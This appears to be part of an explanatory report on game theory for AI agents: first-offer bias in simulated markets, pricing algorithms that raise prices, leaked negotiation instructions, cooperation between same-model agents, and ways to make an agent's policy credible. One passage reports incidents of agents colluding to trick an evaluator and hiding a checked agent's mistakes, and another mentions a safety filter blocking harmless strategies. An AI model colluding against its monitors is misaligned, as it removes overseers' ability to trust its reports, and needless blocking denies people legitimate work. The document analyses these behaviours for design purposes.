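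Claude Opus 4.6 made the original 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 with 78, so recent models interpret documents of this kind in much the same way. In eight of Fable 5's rounds, a safety filter mistook a harmless strategy for a cybersecurity threat, and another model had to decide instead. A follower's filter can therefore block a leader's document even when the document is clear.

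The recipient had all four ingredients of leadership, but the models only applied strategies that others had written. Glass suggests that the models in *CoopEval* might cooperate conditionally if they could read their opponent's policy. Testing this would require letting the models choose their own strategies.

### When the first offer wins

An agent can also gain from being first if the other agent favours whatever arrives first. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, found this effect to be strong in a simulated market where some agents shop for customers and others represent businesses such as restaurants. A shopping agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one. Its instructions are to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price. The largest market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

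All the models were severely biased towards the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

Of the four ingredients, this effect depends only on timing. Suppose a meal is worth $22 to a customer, one restaurant offers it for $12, and another then offers the same meal for $10. The customer's best response is to take the second offer, which leaves a gain of $12 instead of $10. If an agent takes the first offer, that restaurant gets the sale because its offer came first, not because it had committed to anything. In game theory, the restaurant that quotes last would have the advantage here, since it can undercut a price it has seen.

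Taking the first offer can be a best response if waiting is costly or a better offer is unlikely to come. An experimenter could separate the two kinds of advantage by changing one condition at a time:

| Change to the experiment | Advantage from the other side's best response | Advantage from a bias towards the first arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Show all offers together, in random order | Remains | Disappears |
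| Let the first mover change its choice after the other side has responded | Disappears | Remains |
| Add a later option that is clearly better for the other side | The other side takes the better option | The other side still takes the first |

The bias may also explain why some agents did worse with more choice. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, total benefit to customers fell by about 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more reasoning. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with more results talk to more unsuitable businesses, one of which is likely to make the first offer. But most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found, so some of the decline may come from contacting the wrong ones.

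A business that knows about the bias has reason to answer quickly and charge more. Businesses may then compete on speed, as agents do in a commitment race, but here a business only has to reach a careless buyer before anyone else. The platform could remove the incentive by holding the offers and delivering them together.

The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025. *PriceBench*, a September 2026 benchmark for booking agents, treats the first-offer effect as something a model must overcome before its preferences can be measured. If a model picks an option because of its position, its choice doesn't show how it weighs price against quality. A leader has the same problem, because it cannot work out its best commitment against a follower that responds to the order of the messages instead of their content.

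## How can the theory be applied to a planned deployment?

Before deploying an agent, its owner can predict whether it will lead or follow by asking seven questions about it and each kind of agent it will meet. The table applies these questions to the press-or-hold game, starting from the simplest case of leadership. In that case, only Column can inspect, it sees Row's exact action without error or cost, and Row's program is final and cannot respond to Column, so Row presses and Column yields. Each line of the table changes one answer and keeps the rest the same.

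| Question | Answer | Roles | Payoffs (Row, Column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who can inspect whom? | Only Column inspects Row | Row leads | 5, 2 |
| | Neither inspects the other | Nobody leads | 4, 4 |
| | Each reads the other's program | Depends on which equilibrium the owners expect | 4, 4 or 5, 2 or 6, 3 |
| 2. What does the reader see? | The action | Row leads | 5, 2 |
| | Only the odds | Row leads with a mixed strategy | 5.5, 2.5 |
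| | Only tests that Row's program can recognise | Nobody leads | 4, 4 |
| 3. How often is the reader wrong? | It sometimes sees nothing, but knows when | Row leads if this happens less than half the time | 5, 2 |
| | 5 per cent of the time, without knowing when | Row may keep or lose its lead | Row gets 4 to 4.94 |
| | 25 to 75 per cent of the time | Nobody leads | 4, 4 |
| 4. What does looking cost? | Less than half a point | Row may keep or lose its lead | Row gets 4 or 5 |
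| | More than half a point | Nobody leads | 4, 4 |
| 5. Will the inspected program run? | Yes | Row leads | 5, 2 |
| | Row's owner will probably swap it | Nobody leads | 4, 4 |
| 6. Can Row's program respond to Column's choice? | No | Row leads by pressing | 5, 2 |
| | Yes | Row leads with a threat to press | 6, 3 |
| 7. Who fixes their program last? | Column, after reading Row's | Row leads | 5, 2 |
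| | Row, after reading Column's | Column leads | 4, 4 |
| | Both commit without reading | Their commitments may clash | 3, 1 at worst |

Starting with question 5 makes sense because the other answers matter little if Row's owner can replace the program at will. Both sides also need to know the answers.

The same agent can have different roles with different partners. It might lead customers who can look up its prices, and follow a competitor whose program its owner has read. The owner also has to work out the payoffs, because the questions don't show whether a role is worth having. For example, leading helps in the press-or-hold game but hurts in matching pennies.

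### Pricing software that reacts at different speeds

For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They don't say which retailer was which, but report that two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday. When one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest retailers changed theirs 13 and 34 per cent more often over the next three days.

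The slower firm is the leader here. Its price stays fixed for days, and the faster firm sees it and responds. Brown and MacKay illustrate the effect with two firms that have no costs, where each sells 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price:

| Faster firm's speed | Slower firm's price | Faster firm's price | Slower firm's profit | Faster firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the slower firm's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
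| Twice as fast | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Instant | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

The slower firm knows that its rival will undercut any price it sets, so it gains little by setting a low one. It sets a higher price, and the faster firm sets one slightly below it. Both earn more than they would at equal speeds, but the faster firm, which is the follower, gains more. In the press-or-hold game, the follower loses because the leader floods the market instead of raising its price.

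The retailers' prices fit this pattern. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30 per cent more. Shipping costs do not seem to explain the gap, though differences between the retailers' customers might. A simulation based on these data compared unequal speeds with simultaneous pricing. Unequal speeds raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent, and reduced consumer surplus (the value consumers get beyond what they pay) by 4 per cent.

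Better evidence of cause and effect comes from petrol stations in Melbourne. Australia's five largest petrol retailers used to share every station's prices every 15 or 30 minutes through a private platform, Informed Sources. The competition authority sued, and under a settlement in December 2015 one retailer left the platform; the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026) identifies it as Coles. The platform then sent people to record prices once a day at three quarters of Coles's stations, so the other retailers could still follow Coles's prices, but Coles could no longer keep up with theirs.

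Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that Coles changed its prices less often and set them higher. Its margin rose by 5.9 cents a litre and its rivals' margins by 3.4 cents, increases of around 50 per cent. Coles lost a third of its market share and its profit rose by only 4 per cent, while its rivals' profits rose by 38 to 77 per cent. Coles became the leader by losing the ability to see its rivals' prices, much like the players in Copenhagen who chose not to see the other side's demand. But in Melbourne the followers made most of the profit, at the expense of drivers, who paid higher prices.

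The faster firm can take over as leader if its pricing rule stays in force longer than its rival's prices. It then has a fixed rule that responds to the rival, as in a reverse Stackelberg game. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) shows that such a firm can earn more than its share of the profit from collusion, and that customers can be worse off than if the firms had colluded.

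In the two-firm example, each firm would earn 1.5 by colluding. If the faster firm reacts instantly and can never change its rule, it could charge about 1.34 as long as its rival charges 1.66, and undercut any other price. The rival would earn about 1.13 by charging 1.66 and no more at any other price, so the faster firm would earn about 1.77. Brown and MacKay find that the software can push a rival into raising its price even if the rival doesn't know about the software. If the rival tries out prices and keeps whatever earns more, the software can match its cuts so quickly that they never seem to attract customers.

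### Pricing software that rivals can decode

*Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2016) studies firms that can learn each other's pricing programs over time and occasionally revise their own. It concludes that, under certain conditions, the firms' joint profits always end up close to what a monopolist would earn.

*Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2026) gives an example with two sellers. Each earns 2 if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Suppose seller B's program always charges the low price. Seller A can install a program that matches B's price, which costs A nothing for now. When B next revises its program, B knows that A will match any low price, so B switches to the high price and both earn 2. A leads because its program was already in place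 when B chose.

In *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), the main paper, sellers decode a rival's program by experimenting with their own prices. The program responds only to the current price, so a seller can try each price and record the response. The program cannot distinguish these trials from real competition. A program that also responded to past prices could mislead a rival, like the followers that pretended to have other preferences.

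Salcedo's result requires owners to revise their programs very rarely. In Lamba and Zhuk's simulations, the high price was the only possible outcome at a revision rate equivalent to about once every 30 years with a 5 per cent interest rate. With several revisions a year, many outcomes are possible. But if each seller considers only its rival's current program when revising its own, neither earns less than under competition, and at least one eventually earns roughly a monopolist's profit or more.

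These models leave out other ways sellers compete. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* describes a study of nearly 2,400 product searches on Amazon, where sellers also compete to be seen. The study found that prices fell in categories where algorithmic pricing was common and shoppers considered few options.

### When only one negotiator is exposed

Suppose two agents negotiate the sale of a machine that is worth $1,000 to the buyer and $400 to the seller, and the buyer's instructions to its agent have leaked to the seller. If the buyer told its agent to start at $500 and go up to $1,000 if necessary, the seller can hold out for nearly $1,000. If the buyer told it to offer $500 once and leave if the seller refuses, the seller does best to accept, and the buyer gains $500.

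The buyer's agent is the leader in both cases, as long as its instructions stay in force. But only the second set of instructions is a good commitment. Owners who expect privacy are likely to write instructions closer to the first set, so a leak can turn their agent into a leader with a bad strategy.

What the other side learns depends on what is exposed:

| What is exposed | What the other side can do | What it still doesn't know |
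|---|---|---|
| Weights | Rehearse the negotiation with guessed instructions | The real instructions and limits |
| Instructions | Read the agent's limits and rules | How the model will apply them, unless it can query the same model |
| Both | Rehearse with a copy of the agent | Future random draws and later changes |

A seller with the weights of the buyer's agent could rehearse the negotiation thousands of times and choose the opening that works best. It might discover that the agent favours the first offer, as the shopping agents in the Magentic Marketplace experiment did. The agent's owner would not see these rehearsals. If the agent samples its words at random, the seller learns only how likely each response is, but that may be enough to find a profitable opening.

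The seller also has to judge whether leaked instructions are genuine and current. An owner could leak "offer $500 once" on purpose and give the agent different instructions. A seller that knows this has no more reason to believe a leak than an announcement. An owner who learns of a real leak can replace the instructions with ones the seller hasn't seen, but can't make published weights private again.

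None of the experiments described here showed one negotiator the other's weights or instructions. Several instead told a negotiator what a deal was worth to the other side. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), each of ten models bargained over a price with a copy of itself. An even split scored 1 and a failure to agree scored 0. When both sides learned each other's exact values instead of only whether a deal was possible, the average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol but fell from 0.71 to 0.17 for Grok 4.7.

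Evidence on one-sided information is mixed. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), better-informed agents made softer opening offers, conceded more and did not get a better price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) likewise distinguishes between knowing the other side's priorities and using them, and tests whether prompting the agents to trade concessions narrows the gap between the two. But *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that large differences in information led to exploitation, while moderate ones could prevent a deal.

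An owner should not take much comfort from agents' failure to use what they know, because rehearsal would let the other side find a good strategy by trial and error instead of reasoning. This is an inference from the theory, but it suggests that owners should write instructions they would be content for the other side to read. But an agent needs to know its owner's limit to judge offers. Erdogan and colleagues suggest that both sides could give such details to a mediator, which would propose a deal without revealing them.

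### Agents built on the same model

In December 2025, about seventy Anthropic employees let agents buy and sell goods for them in an experiment called Project Deal. Erdogan and colleagues report that the agents closed 186 deals worth over $4,000. Every agent was a version of Claude, so each negotiated with a closely related model.

An agent can try to predict a closely related agent by asking what it would do in the other's position, which takes very little compute. Neither agent leads, because each can predict the other and neither settles its choice first. Each may reason that if it cooperates, the other probably will too. This reasoning holds under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory.

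In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0 per cent similarity, became fully cooperative somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but never at higher levels. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

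The models often treated the similarity score as the probability *s* that the other player would make the same choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the section on program games, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. If a dissimilar player always defects, an agent averages 2*s* − (1 − *s*) = 3*s* − 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it should cooperate when *s* is above one third. A few models assumed that a dissimilar player would do the opposite of what they did. Defecting then averages 3(1 − *s*), so an agent should cooperate only when *s* is above two thirds.

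Agents built on the same base model will not necessarily behave the same way. Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies would also need the same instructions, surrounding software and numerical precision. Agents may overestimate how similar they are. When models judged their similarity by reading each other's reasoning, they consistently rated it high. Gemini and Claude models even responded to similarity scores that were random noise. An agent could exploit this by claiming to be similar and then defecting.

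Cooperation between the agents may also harm other people. If two sellers use the same model, their agents could cooperate by keeping prices high. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes an experiment in which two copies of a simple learning algorithm kept prices high. But the copies learned by trial and error to punish price cuts, so their similarity may not have caused the high prices.

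If one agent's job is to check another, cooperating could mean hiding the other agent's mistakes. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for others. Such sacrifices could come from mutual prediction or from a shared goal, and the two call for different remedies. Using a different base model for the checker might make prediction harder but would not remove a goal that both models had learned.

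### Making an inspected policy credible

Question 5 is whether the program that others inspect is the one that will run. An owner can offer three kinds of assurance, which differ in what they prove and how practical they are.

Attestation by trusted hardware is the most developed way to check that an agent is running the program the other side inspected. A chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software loaded on it and signs the fingerprint with a key that the owner is not supposed to be able to extract. The other side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the inspected program. For a language-model agent, the fingerprint has to cover the weights, the instructions and the settings for random sampling, because changing any of these can change the policy. The other side also needs to know that the agent's actions can come only from that machine.

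Intel and AMD sell processors with this feature, and Nvidia has included it in its data-centre AI chips since the H100 generation. The feature protects less well against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers published an attack, TEE.fail, that could extract signing keys from Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. An agent's owner may have this access, so a machine run by an independent company offers better assurance.

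A cryptographic proof can show that a particular output came from a particular model and input, without revealing the weights. It doesn't rely on trusted hardware, but it takes far more computing than running the model. In 2024, the zkLLM system could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. That might be acceptable for one large contract, but not for an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day. Such a proof shows only afterwards that the agent followed its policy. It becomes a commitment if the marketplace rejects every action without a valid proof, just as the Airlock blocks actions that would break a contract.

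Escrow makes changing the policy expensive but not impossible. An owner leaves money with a third party and loses it if the agent departs from the inspected program. If Column yields, Row's owner gains one point by swapping a pressing program for one that holds. If the third party catches half of all swaps, the deposit must be worth more than two points. Escrow needs no new technology, and smart contracts can hold deposits automatically, but someone still has to detect the swap. Escrow therefore works best alongside attestation or where the agent's actions reveal a breach.

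None of these assurances helps much if both sides have to give up options and neither wants to go first. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) compares this problem to nuclear disarmament. Two agents could take turns adding code that rules out some of their own actions, each checking the other's last step before taking its own. The steps must be arranged so that neither agent gains by stopping early, which is not always possible.

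### Choosing how much agents can see

Whoever designs a marketplace or a system of agents can decide much of this in advance. The main options affect different people:

| Design | Effect on the agents' owners | Effect on others | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides see more | Helps them trust each other, but can lead to excessive demands | Customers lose if sellers coordinate, and checks fail if agents collude | Petrol data, experiments and simulations |
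| Both sides see less | Removes the leader's advantage and can prevent deals that depend on trust | Makes collusion harder | Mostly theory |
| One side sees more, and sellers compete on price | Both gain, and the follower usually gains more | Customers pay more | Retail and petrol data |
| One side sees more, in a game like press-or-hold | The leader gains and the follower loses | Depends on the game | Theory and laboratory experiments |

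Experiments with language models show that giving everyone more information can leave even the agents worse off. Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of agents trade two kinds of goods, and revealed either the other side's exact values or only which good it valued more. Revealing exact values raised Claude Sonnet 5's gains from 72 to 86 per cent of the maximum, but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 98 to 91 per cent. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, full disclosure led agents to demand better prices, and profitable trades failed, with Claude Opus 5.5's gains falling from 94 to 64 per cent. A designer may do better to reveal only enough for agents to find a good deal, and should test this again whenever the models change.

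Even when programs are readable, their owners may not understand what will happen when the programs interact. Critch and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to assume designers are in equilibrium if they cannot foresee the outcome of a single game. Brown and MacKay mention two sellers of a book on Amazon. The first set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each rule was simple, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent a round, until it reached nearly $24 million.

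A designer who restricts information must consider who can still see whom. In Melbourne, the original two-sided sharing had already helped retailers coordinate. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports that it raised margins by about 30 per cent. Removing only Coles's access left drivers worse off. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024) warn in *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* that removing a single participant may not break up coordination. Their early follow-up work suggests that removing more than one might.

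An online marketplace could instead make all sellers update their prices at the same moments. In Brown and MacKay's model this restores competitive prices, but only if the sellers' programs don't respond to one another. In the two-firm example, if each program charges 1 plus a third of its rival's price, both charge 1.5, which is the collusive price, and neither can gain by changing its program. The rule contains no sudden punishment for a regulator to point to. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist who has studied this problem, told Quanta Magazine that "it's hard to figure out what to rule out".

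A marketplace may not want to stop this. In a later paper, Brown and MacKay find that a marketplace that puts sellers' profits first has an incentive to let some of them use faster software and make lasting commitments. Someone other than the marketplace would then need to protect customers.

The simulations by Duclaux and colleagues support less transparency between agents that check one another. Kundu and colleagues' results suggest that hiding similarity scores would not be enough, because three models cooperated when they were told only that a score existed. Hiding the agents' reasoning from each other as well may be safer, but nobody has tested whether this prevents collusion.

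Less transparency can also prevent useful cooperation. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two agents each provide part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part. Both agents care mostly about overall quality, but each gets a small bonus for choosing the lower level. Each therefore wants to go one step below the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2 instead of the 9 they would get at the highest quality. If each could read the other's program, both could commit to the highest quality on condition that the other did the same, and the service's users would benefit too.
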